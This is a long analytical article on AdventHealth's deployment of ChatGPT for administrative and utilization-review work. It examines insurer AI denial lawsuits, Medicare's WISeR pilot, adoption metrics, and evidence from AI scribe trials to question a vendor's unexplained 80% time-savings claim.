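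The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the program to cut off coverage. According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials were overturned on appeal, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so we can infer almost nothing from them about the other 9,980 denials. Potter explains that the "90% error rate" critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from this complaint.

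A Senate investigation provides better evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using its subsidiary naviHealth and naviHealth's nH Predict program in 2019. The program's effect is hard to separate from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

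The judge has let the families' contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. In August the families were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

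Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky, where the two sides were still exchanging evidence in July, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2026). In California, patients are suing Cigna over PxDx, software that compares procedures with diagnoses. They allege that it let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge has narrowed the case. The *Minute Order* (2026) removed only one plaintiff, although the court's list of filings includes an "order of dismissal" from August 2026. Two other plaintiffs and the proposed class remain. None of the three cases has reached a trial on the main allegations.

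### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the government began requiring it for certain services in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Florida, where AdventHealth has its largest group of hospitals, isn't one of the six. The pilot covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, not the choice between inpatient and observation status. It is still the clearest recent example of AI in Medicare's own payment decisions.

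Private companies review the requests with AI and receive a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, which gives them a reason to deny requests. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

Use of these services fell quickly. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than the researchers expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it couldn't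 yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The gap narrowed after the first three months, which suggests that disruption from the launch caused part of the drop.

Hanson reports that in February, Medicare officials told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, staff said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The contractors that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread denials and reports of harm to patients. Her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to get the records. Hanson is more cautious, concluding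 that the letters released in October show serious delays but do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

WISeR may not last. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that keeps the program running expires on 11 December.

### The insurers' case: hospitals use AI to bill more

Insurers and some policy analysts say hospitals' AI raises bills and administrative costs. Medicare normally pays for each service or stay, so a hospital earns more by providing more care or by documenting a case in a way that brings a higher payment. CMS justified WISeR partly with an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste. That estimate covers the whole health system and doesn't measure how much hospitals' AI adds to costs.

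AdventHealth has a tool, separate from ChatGPT and made by a company called Iodine, that illustrates the insurers' concern. *How AdventHealth is Using AI to Connect Clinical and Rev Cycle Teams* (Gale, 2025) reports that the tool ranks patients' charts by "documentation opportunity", so that staff can review those where better records would most improve quality measures and reimbursement. "Rev cycle" is short for revenue cycle, a hospital's billing and collection work. If a doctor treated a patient's kidney failure but forgot to record it, adding the diagnosis makes the chart more accurate and may also raise the payment. This isn't overbilling, but a tool that looks for missing diagnoses will be less useful for finding ones that the hospital shouldn't have claimed.

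Administrative costs could rise even if AI makes each case quicker. When a rationale takes two minutes to write instead of ten, a hospital has time to contest smaller denials, and the insurer has to respond. The insurer can also review more claims if software does the first reading. Michael Barnett, one of the WISeR researchers, questioned whether the extra work of prior authorization would be worthwhile if it made little difference to who gets care.

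AI companies can sell to both hospitals and insurers. Landi reports that Cigna and CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, are among the companies testing OpenAI's computer-use agents on work that includes referrals and prior authorizations. A hospital could soon use an OpenAI model to write a request that an insurer reviews with another OpenAI model. In July, Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum is partnering with Anthropic* (2026) reported that UnitedHealth's Optum had partnered with Anthropic.

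## How did AdventHealth get its staff to use it?

Physician advisors had an obvious use for ChatGPT, because they do the same kind of review many times a day. Many other AdventHealth staff weren't sure what to do with it. OpenAI quotes Purinton saying that the hardest part of AI in health care is "getting humans to use it safely, consistently, and at scale". AdventHealth therefore decided to "treat adoption as the product". It set usage targets, had staff teach one another, and presented ChatGPT as a way to save time.

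### Unapproved chatbots in hospitals

The main argument for supplying an approved chatbot is that staff will otherwise use unapproved ones. Surveys suggest that the early experiments by AdventHealth's employees weren't unusual.

In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 US health care professionals, half of them administrators. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 15% of the doctors and 19% of the administrators admitted using a tool their organisation hadn't authorised. A further 40% of respondents had seen one at work but not used it, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. About one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. The most common reason was to work faster. Wolters Kluwer sells approved AI tools to hospitals, so it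 benefits if hospitals take the problem seriously.

Use of any generative AI, approved or not, is probably much higher. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* found that 65.3% of 1,136 US nurses had used it for a work task in the past year. The nurses came from a commercial online panel, which may attract people comfortable with technology.

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, studied what doctors use unapproved tools for by analysing written answers that 357 Swedish physicians gave in the winter of 2023–24. The doctors mostly described using ChatGPT through personal accounts, for example to get a second opinion on a rare case or to write to patients. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common such use was. The researchers argue that hospitals shouldn't rely only on banning the tools,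 because they meet real needs. In a commentary on the study, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) say that doctors are adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them.

An approved chatbot may not replace the others, though. Boston Children's Hospital launched its own, InternalGPT, in late 2023. In *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026) asked employees who had signed up but never used it, or had soon stopped, why they weren't using it. Some said they had another AI platform or didn't need one that complied with HIPAA. None of these studies measured whether unapproved use fell after a hospital provided an approved chatbot.

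### Peer groups and "time back"

AdventHealth's leaders concluded early that isolated pilots wouldn't change much. A pilot with 20 people in one department can show whether a tool helps them, but everyone else carries on as before. AdventHealth still runs pilots to measure results in particular workflows, though it doesn't depend on them to spread the tool.

AdventHealth had rolled out its clinical AI more slowly. In Jacksonville Business Journal's *AdventHealth’s AI chief outlines careful approach to tech integration in health care*, a 2025 interview, Purinton described introducing ambient scribes one medical practice at a time. Doctors got training and could experiment before using the software with real patients. He said administrative uses had grown faster because they were further from patient care and so raised fewer worries about reliability. A broad rollout is easier to justify for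 budget memos than for medical questions, but ChatGPT for Healthcare handles both. OpenAI doesn't say whether AdventHealth's doctors got it more gradually than its office staff.

AdventHealth relied on peer groups instead of large central training programmes. Finance and HR staff each worked with colleagues in their own field, sharing prompts (the instructions they give ChatGPT) and ways of working.

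The Boston survey offers some support for this. Of 142 employees who replied, 51.4% said they hadn't had time to explore the chatbot and 21.8% couldn't work out how to use it. Only 4.2% said it hadn't solved their problem or that its output wasn't useful. The response rate was about 10%, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. A colleague's tested prompt would help with both common complaints, but a peer group can also spread a bad prompt, such as one that leaves a required paragraph out of every policy summary. OpenAI doesn't say who checks the prompts that staff share.

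Purinton summed up the message to staff as "We talk about time back". He had been less careful in early 2025, when he told Becker's Hospital Review that he wanted to turn tasks that took hours, days or weeks into "faster, automated processes". Automating a task is one way to save time on it, but a payroll clerk who hears that management wants to automate payroll may reasonably worry about their job, and is unlikely to volunteer ideas.

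### Uses in finance, HR and IT

OpenAI describes the non-clinical uses only in general terms. Staff start documents and plans from a ChatGPT draft, put policies and announcements into a structured format, and turn notes into lists of actions. For example, an HR manager might use it to turn a long leave policy into a table of who qualifies for what. A finance analyst could have it draft an explanation of why a hospital went over budget, and an IT manager could turn notes from a call about a system failure into a list of repairs.

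Stanford Medicine Children's Health provides much better evidence. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* (Black, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,503 conversations with the organisation's secure chatbot from April 2024 to February 2025. About 98% came from "non-clinicians", a group that included nurses as well as office staff. Writing emails and documents made up 53.9% of use, followed by summarising or reworking text (9.1%) and brainstorming (6.7%). Coding made up only 2.6%.

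Another 5.9% were medical questions. One user asked for possible diagnoses for a patient who had abdominal pain and was taking three epilepsy drugs. The researchers suggest that such questions came from the few clinicians on the system or from staff who deal with insurers. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a chatbot for administrative staff will get only administrative questions.

### Messages per user per business day

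AdventHealth's main measure of adoption is the number of messages per user per business day:

**Messages per user per business day = messages sent ÷ (users × business days)**

Suppose a department has 1,000 ChatGPT accounts and sends 42,000 messages in a month with 21 business days. Only 400 people use the tool that month, and on an average day only 200 do. The result depends on who counts as a user, which OpenAI doesn't specify:

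| Definition of "user" | Users | Messages per user per business day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone with an account | 1,000 | 2 |
| Anyone who sent a message that month | 400 | 5 |
| Anyone who sent a message that day (average) | 200 | 10 |

Whether use appears to be rising or falling can also depend on the definition. Suppose 100 people who each averaged one message a day stop using ChatGPT, and everyone else's use stays the same. The department now sends 39,900 messages a month. The figure falls from 2 to 1.9 per account but rises from 5 to 6.3 per monthly active user, because the people who stopped had been lowering that average.

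Counting every account causes a different problem during a rollout, because the average can fall while total use rises. If the original department gave accounts to another 1,000 people, and they sent 10,500 messages in their first month, total use would rise by a quarter but the figure per account would fall from 2 to 1.25. AdventHealth would need to know how many people use the tool as well as how much they use it.

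AdventHealth leaves out weekends and holidays so that it can compare months fairly. This works well for an office, but many nurses and doctors work on those days. If AdventHealth also leaves out weekend messages, it misses some of their work, and if it counts the messages but not the days, it overstates their use of ChatGPT.

The Boston data show how much adoption and benefit figures can depend on who is counted. Of the 2,149 employees who requested access to InternalGPT, 52.8% used it at least once, but those users were about 7% of the hospital's staff. Regular users who answered a survey estimated that it made them 30% more productive. Rader and colleagues calculated that if all 461 regular users gained that much, the benefit would be worth $18.9 million a year. That is about $41,000 per regular user, $8,800 per account or $1,200 per employee. Only 92 people answered the survey, and the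 researchers' low estimate of the benefit is a third as large.

Averages also don't show how unevenly people use a chatbot. In Boston, the top 20% of users accounted for 69.4% of the tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), and the bottom half for 5.6%.

### Can staff raise the figure without doing better work?

A message counts the same whether the answer is excellent, wrong or never read. If one HR employee gets a good job advert from a single prompt and another needs six corrections, the second appears to be the heavier user. Better prompts from a peer group could therefore reduce the number of messages. The Stanford conversations included requests for a joke and for Tesla's share price, and each would count as much as a request for help with an insurance appeal.

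AdventHealth sets targets for the measure and reviews it regularly, which makes the problem worse. Staff who need a higher number can split one request into five or ask ChatGPT to reword emails that don't need it. No public evidence shows that anyone at AdventHealth has done this. The risk depends partly on whether the targets apply to individuals or whole departments, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

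AdventHealth also measures workflow performance, meaning time per task, turnaround time and volume of work. These measures work well for utilization management, where each case has a beginning and an end and the health record logs timestamps. If reviewers sent twice as many messages but took just as long on each case, managers could see that the extra messages hadn't helped.

It is less convincing for the rest of the deployment. No system records when an HR manager starts thinking about an email. OpenAI says teams across departments "report" spending less time on repetitive work and going through fewer rounds of rework, but it gives no figures. This sounds like the self-reported evidence that AdventHealth says it avoids. Finance and HR could at least count how often a manager sends a draft back for changes, with and without ChatGPT.

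### How OpenAI measures use

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) made a similar comparison among OpenAI's business customers. It found that companies at the 95th percentile of use sent about twice as many messages per seat as the median company. A seat is a paid account, so this corresponds to the first row of the table above. Workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker. Total weekly messages had grown about eightfold in a year, but the average worker sent only 30% more, so most of the growth came from new users.

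The same report said that users estimated they saved 40 to 60 minutes per active day, so someone who uses ChatGPT only on Mondays would save that much per week. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the size or origin of the companies that took part.

By August 2026, OpenAI had switched its main measure to output tokens per active user, which is roughly the amount of text the AI produces for each person who uses it. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks companies by this measure. In June, the top 10% of companies produced 8.3 times as much per user as typical ones, up from 2.6 times in January. These figures aren't comparable with the twofold gap from December, because OpenAI had changed what it counted, which people it divided by and which companies it compared.

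The change makes sense now that more people use agents. One message to Codex can start a long task that produces far more text than an ordinary chat, and Codex accounted for 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT in June. Message counts may understate use at AdventHealth as it gives staff Codex and ChatGPT Work, since someone who delegates a whole report might send fewer messages than someone who asks for help with each paragraph. Tokens are an imperfect measure too, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a short answer can be very valuable and a long one can add little.

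*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that OpenAI released alongside the August report, uses four measures of how intensively a company uses AI: messages per employee, tokens per employee, the share of employees active each week, and messages per active user. It says that no single measure is enough. Early-career staff send the most messages and executives relatively few, with a gap of 13 a week, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). An AdventHealth department with many trainees might therefore score well whatever its managers do.

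Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the report found no statistically significant link between revenue per employee and how much employees used ChatGPT. The revenue figures predate the companies' adoption of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether using it more raises revenue. OpenAI employs three of the report's five authors and paid the other two as contractors.

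### How AdventHealth vets AI tools

Purinton set up AdventHealth's Clinical AI Advisory Board in 2023, according to Flare Capital's *Rob Purinton*. The board brought together doctors, IT experts, data scientists and vendors, including Microsoft. In an interview with Siwicki, in *AdventHealth has formed an AI Advisory Board*, Purinton described a funnel. The board starts with a problem, such as sepsis or doctors' burnout, considers many possible solutions and narrows them down to one. Its questions are roughly these:

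- Does the tool fit AdventHealth's mission and vision?
- Will it work with the existing technology?
- Is it safe, ethical and transparent enough to keep evaluating?
- Can it handle the volume of a large health system?
- How will it improve clinicians' work?
- If it is supposed to cut costs, how soon will it pay for itself?
- What effect does it have once staff are using it?

The solutions don't have to involve AI. AdventHealth's Epic system already uses simple rules to warn clinicians about allergies and drug interactions, and a new AI tool has to compete with alternatives like these. Purinton said some vendors couldn't readily answer the questions and seemed to think a sensible workflow and a good return on investment were enough. The vetting can stop a purchase, as it did with the tool AdventHealth rejected because the data would have gone overseas. Cashio quotes Purinton as saying his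 team has to "look under the hood" to see where data goes and how a vendor uses it.

By November 2025, AdventHealth had two levels of governance. Purinton told R1, a company that sells billing services to hospitals, that an executive committee and a technical group that met weekly weighed the risks and rewards of each tool (*AdventHealth embraces AI across the enterprise*, 2025). He wanted evaluations to be quick and to follow outside standards. Speed was probably necessary, because AdventHealth already had more than 81 AI applications in early 2025 and was adding more each month. It isn't clear whether the earlier advisory board still exists.

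ChatGPT doesn't fit the funnel very well. A stroke-detection tool addresses one problem, and the board can compare it with other ways of solving that problem. Almost every employee uses ChatGPT differently, and most of those uses emerge after the hospital approves it. AdventHealth hasn't published its review of ChatGPT, so outsiders don't know which uses it considered or ruled out.

Black and colleagues recommend that, after launch, hospitals use a dashboard to monitor what kinds of requests each department makes. The dashboard would send an alert if, for example, a non-clinical department suddenly started asking many clinical questions. AdventHealth tracks how many messages its staff send, but it hasn't said whether it tracks what they ask.

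## Did it cut administrative work by 80 percent?

No public evidence shows that AdventHealth cut its administrative work by 80%. The figure probably describes a single task, and it may come from an illustration rather than a measurement. In the best studies of AI scribes at other hospitals, clinicians saved about 20 minutes a day or less on average.

### What OpenAI published

In the results panel, OpenAI labels the 80% a "Reduction in time spent on administrative tasks" but doesn't say which tasks, how many people did them, over what period, or what it compared them with. The number doesn't appear again in the text. OpenAI also says that care teams are "reclaiming hours each week" and that the patient experience has measurably improved, but gives no measurements for either.

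The only other numbers on the page that work out to an 80% reduction are in a remark by Purinton. "If you take a 10-minute task and make it two", he said, and do that a thousand times a week, "that's real capacity". OpenAI also says a physician advisor often spends ten minutes reviewing a case, so the 80% may refer to those reviews.

But Purinton's sentence starts with "if". He also spoke conditionally of compressing a ten-minute review "meaningfully", and OpenAI calls shorter reviews "the goal" in utilization management. If AdventHealth had measured a fall from ten minutes to two, it would have been natural to say so. Purinton does say "We can see exactly how many minutes have improved", so AdventHealth presumably has measured figures, which could be better or worse than 80%. The panel's figure might also come from a pilot of some other task, and Purinton may have chosen round numbers to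 match it, so the match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the figure describes a single task.

Some news coverage made the claim broader. Becker's Hospital Review put "Overall" before the 80%, which turned a figure for unnamed tasks into one for the whole system. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AdventHealth Cuts Admin Time 80% With ChatGPT* described easier workloads "Across nine states" and gave the 80% as the result. Developments Today's *A major hospital system is treating AI adoption as an operational rollout* limited the cut to "targeted workflows", which is probably closer to the truth, but OpenAI doesn't say that either.

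Better-documented figures can also be repeated without their original units. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) reported a saving of 16 minutes per visit. The underlying study, published in JAMA in April, found a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. For a doctor with 20 visits in an eight-hour day, the mistake would increase the reported saving from 16 minutes to more than five hours.

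As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor AdventHealth appears to have explained the 80% figure. Tuparov wrote on AdventHealth's website that the health system ties every AI initiative to clear measures of success, including time saved, but gave no results.

### What would a thousand shorter reviews save?

Suppose Purinton's example is real, and physician advisors save eight minutes on each of 1,000 cases a week:

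**1,000 cases × 8 minutes = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours a week**

At 40 hours a week, that is a little over three full-time jobs. This would be a useful saving, especially since doctors do the work. It may also be an underestimate, because a thousand reviews a week across 57 hospitals is fewer than 18 per hospital, and AdventHealth could easily do more. At 5,000 reviews a week, the saving would be about 17 jobs.

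If AdventHealth's 105,000 employees average 32 hours a week, allowing for part-timers, they work about 3.4 million hours a week in total. The 133 hours are still only 0.004% of that, or less than five seconds per employee per week.

An 80% cut in all administrative work would free a tenth of the AdventHealth workforce's time if the average employee spends four hours a week on it. Four hours is an assumption, and is probably too low for an office worker and too high for a hospital cook. At that average, administrative work would take 420,000 hours a week, and the cut would save 336,000 of them, which is as much as 10,500 average employees work. To save that much eight minutes at a time, staff would have to shorten about 2.5 million tasks every week. It is hard to believe that the only public sign of such a large saving would be one number on a vendor's website.

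### Measuring time with the health record

AdventHealth prefers EHR timestamps to staff estimates. The timestamps record when a user opened a chart, typed in a note or signed an order, and analysts can use them to estimate how long someone actively worked on a task.

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of doctors at UCSF, counted the minutes each doctor spent reading, writing and editing clinic notes in Epic, then divided them by the doctor's hours of scheduled appointments. The study counted EHR work as outside working hours if the work took place more than 30 minutes before the day's first appointment or more than 30 minutes after the last one ended.

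The researchers also compared the logs with what doctors believed. Of the 252 doctors who answered a survey after they started using an AI scribe, 86.5% said it had reduced their documentation time. But the size of the reduction they perceived was not significantly associated with the change in the logs. A doctor whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% predicted chance of saying that the scribe had significantly reduced it. Even for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, the chance was only 42.5%. The researchers suggest that a scribe can feel like a time saver because doctors no longer have to remember everything the patient said.

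*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a similar gap. EHR data showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most clinicians surveyed reported saving hours a week. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the survey included everyone and asked about work outside clinic hours. Even so, AdventHealth has good reason to prefer timestamps to self-reported savings.

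Timestamps can also mislead, because work done in ChatGPT happens outside Epic. Suppose a physician advisor used to spend ten minutes reading a chart and writing a rationale in Epic. Now the advisor copies the chart into ChatGPT, reads the summary there, edits the draft and pastes it back. Epic might log only two minutes of activity. If the advisor spent another five minutes in ChatGPT, the review took seven minutes, a saving of 30% rather than the 80% Epic would show.

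AdventHealth could avoid this by measuring from the moment a doctor opens a case until the doctor records a decision. That would include time spent in ChatGPT, but also any phone calls and lunch breaks. OpenAI doesn't say which kind of timestamp AdventHealth uses.

The choice of cases can produce a false saving too. For example, half of all reviews might take five minutes and the other half 15, with or without ChatGPT. If doctors used it only for the easy ones, the average review would take five minutes with ChatGPT and 15 without it, an apparent saving of two-thirds. Doctors do seem to choose easier cases. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of earlier research, describes an emergency department where doctors used an AI scribe for only 11.2% of 8,740 eligible visits. They used it more often for patients who were less seriously ill and didn't need an interpreter.

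The time saved also depends on who takes part. In the UCSF study, doctors who were slow at documentation before they got the scribe saved the most time. A pilot that recruited only such doctors could show a large saving that a wider rollout wouldn't repeat. Some of them might have become faster even without the scribe, if they had been slower than usual in the months before the pilot.

Work can also move to later in the day. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors with a scribe spent 72.6 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during their shift but 9.1 more seconds after it, so about an eighth of the saved time was only postponed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a worse case, a study of 99 clinicians whose documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient while their after-hours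 time in the EHR rose significantly. For a physician advisor, the delayed work might be a second look at the chart weeks later, when the insurer disputes a rationale the advisor approved too quickly. If a colleague takes the insurer's call, the extra time won't be recorded under the original advisor's name.

### Trials of AI scribes

Ambient scribes provide the best evidence on how much time language models save doctors. A scribe writes from a conversation, while AdventHealth's physician advisors have ChatGPT write from a chart, but in both cases the doctor checks a draft instead of writing from scratch.

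UCLA ran one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes, published in NEJM AI as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The trial randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or no AI scribe for two months. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing each note by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, too little to distinguish from chance.

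UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using the AI scribe Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. But doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 seconds of the saving. Comparing Nabla users before and after, without the other group, would have made the scribe look nearly twice as effective as it was. At 20 notes a day, saving 23 seconds per note adds up to less than eight minutes.

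The doctors used the scribes in about three visits out of ten, and roughly 15% of those with access never used theirs. The average saving is therefore smaller than it would be for a doctor who used the scribe often, but it is the right figure for a hospital that pays for everyone's access.

The University of Wisconsin's trial, also in NEJM AI, found a larger effect. The researchers split 66 clinicians into three groups, which started using Abridge's scribe in random order in week 1, week 7 or week 13. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) summarises the result as 21 fewer minutes a day in notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours.

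The estimate of time saved outside working hours is less reliable than the estimate for notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that converting the EHR data to a standard eight-hour day created some extreme values. Without them, the time saved on notes was still about 20 minutes, but the time saved outside working hours fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. If a few extreme values can change a result this much in a carefully planned trial, Purinton's claim to see "exactly" how many minutes have improved is probably too confident.

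The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, is the one that Shroff misreported. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe. It wasn't a randomised trial, and at four of the five systems clinicians chose whether to take part. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among clinicians with a scribe to the change over the same period among those without one.

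For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, documentation time fell by about seven minutes among clinicians with a scribe and rose by about seven minutes among the others. After adjusting for differences in workload and other factors, the researchers estimated the saving at 16 minutes, or 10% of documentation time. A simple before-and-after comparison would have understated the scribe's effect, so a comparison group is useful even to a hospital that is sure its tool works.

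Total time in the EHR fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%, and work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, about 27 minutes of documentation. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of users did so, though the researchers had no usage data for another quarter of them.

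The result for residents (doctors in training) was much more impressive. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, residents with a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour day, but only 37 residents in the study had one. A vendor could have picked this figure for a results panel, and it would have come from a real study in a leading journal.

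Other comparisons have produced results in the same general range. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians in a pilot spent 15.9% less time in notes than a control group, a saving of 1.8 minutes per appointment. Their total EHR time fell by 2.4 minutes, but their after-hours documentation did not change. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours work there fell by up to 16.6%. "Up to" usually means the best result for any group. The 39% may not reflect less work, because a doctor can close a chart hours sooner without spending fewer minutes on it.

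The size of the saving depends on what the AI replaces. In a pilot included in the emergency medicine review, doctors seeing adult patients spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. AdventHealth would face the same problem if some of its physician advisors already had a nurse who prepared good summaries.

These results come from specific products, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably write drafts that need less correction, so the savings today may be larger. The clinicians in the JAMA study also averaged fewer than 30 clinic visits a week, and busier doctors might save more. But none of the average effects is close to 80%, and doctors have to read even a perfect draft to check it for errors.

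### Chart summaries and hospital chatbots

The evidence on chart summaries, which are closer to what AdventHealth does, is weaker. Stanford Health Care built ChatEHR, a chatbot that answers questions about a patient's record. Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information officer, said at a conference that emergency doctors in an early pilot spent 40% less time reviewing charts when they took over patients from colleagues, VentureBeat reported. His claim is more useful than the 80% claim because he named the task and the type of doctor. But reading the chart is only part of a physician advisor's review, so a 40% cut in reading time would shorten the whole review by less than 40% unless ChatGPT cut writing time by as much.

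*The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system that automatically sends chart summaries to staff who treat cancer patients with radiation. After a month, 27% of the staff who answered a survey estimated that it saved them ten minutes or more a day. The study had no timestamps to check these estimates against. People who were more satisfied with the system also reported saving more time, which could mean that saving time made people more satisfied or that people who liked the system gave it generous estimates.

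Evaluations of hospital-wide chatbots often concentrate on who uses them and what they ask. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), Duke Health studied its own chatbot for searching and summarising records, using a language model to help sort staff requests into categories. The 30% productivity gain at Boston Children's was an estimate by regular users. A hospital can learn from this sort of research that its staff find a chatbot worth using, but it has to time chart reviews to learn how long they take.

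### From one task to a working day

A tool can save a lot of time on a task and very little over a day, because people do other things and don't use the tool every time. The calculation is simple:

**Share of the day saved = share of the day spent on the task × share of that work done with the tool × time cut when using it**

The table applies it to three invented employees. Each works eight hours, and ChatGPT cuts the time for the task by 80% whenever they use it.

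| Employee and task | Share of day on task | Share done with ChatGPT | Time saved per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician advisor reviewing cases | 50% | 90% | 173 minutes |
| HR manager drafting documents | 15% | 50% | 29 minutes |
| Ward nurse writing patient instructions | 5% | 30% | 6 minutes |

OpenAI could truthfully advertise an 80% reduction for any of the three. The physician advisor gains by far the most, because the job is mostly one repeated task that suits a language model. Utilization management is therefore a sensible place for AdventHealth to start, but its results are a poor basis for estimating how much time the rest of the staff will save.

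The formula also assumes that nothing else takes longer. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians saw simulated patients with and without a scribe. Documentation took up 36.3% of the consultation without the scribe and 11.2% with it, a drop of 69.1%, which is not far from AdventHealth's 80%. If everything else had stayed the same, consultations would have been about a quarter shorter, but the difference in total length was not statistically significant.

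*Ambient scribe in general practice* found the same pattern with real patients. Observers timed the consultations, which avoids the gaps in EHR logs. Documentation took 42.7 fewer seconds per consultation, but the consultations were no shorter. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may spend some of the saved time checking records, following up test results or answering patients' messages. This may well be good for patients, but a hospital can't also count those minutes as a shorter working day.

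### A study AdventHealth could run

AdventHealth could settle the question for its own physician advisors by copying Wisconsin's staggered rollout. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the researchers chose this design because they couldn't give the scribe to everyone at once. Most hospitals have the same problem with new software and could use the people still waiting as a comparison group. Choosing the order at random would keep the keenest users from all going first.

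It is too late to do this for physician advisors who already have ChatGPT. But AdventHealth could stagger the next addition, such as the Epic connection, or randomise cases instead of doctors. A computer would randomly assign each new case to review with or without ChatGPT. Both groups would then have about the same mix of easy and hard cases, and each doctor would work both ways. Some doctors would probably not follow the assignment for every case. The analysts should still count each case in its assigned group, because otherwise the doctors' choices would make the mix of easy and hard cases uneven again.

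The main outcome should be the total time spent on each case. AdventHealth could add the minutes logged in Epic and ChatGPT to any time staff spent on the case over the next two months, including calls with the insurer. It could also have someone time a few doctors with a stopwatch to check that the logs capture most of the work.

The study would also need to measure the quality of decisions, since a reviewer could finish in two minutes by reading less carefully. Independent physician advisors could review a random sample again without knowing which cases involved ChatGPT. AdventHealth should also compare how often each group recommended inpatient care and how often insurers or auditors later disagreed. An editorial published with the JAMA study criticized research on scribes for concentrating on "outcomes that are easiest to count".

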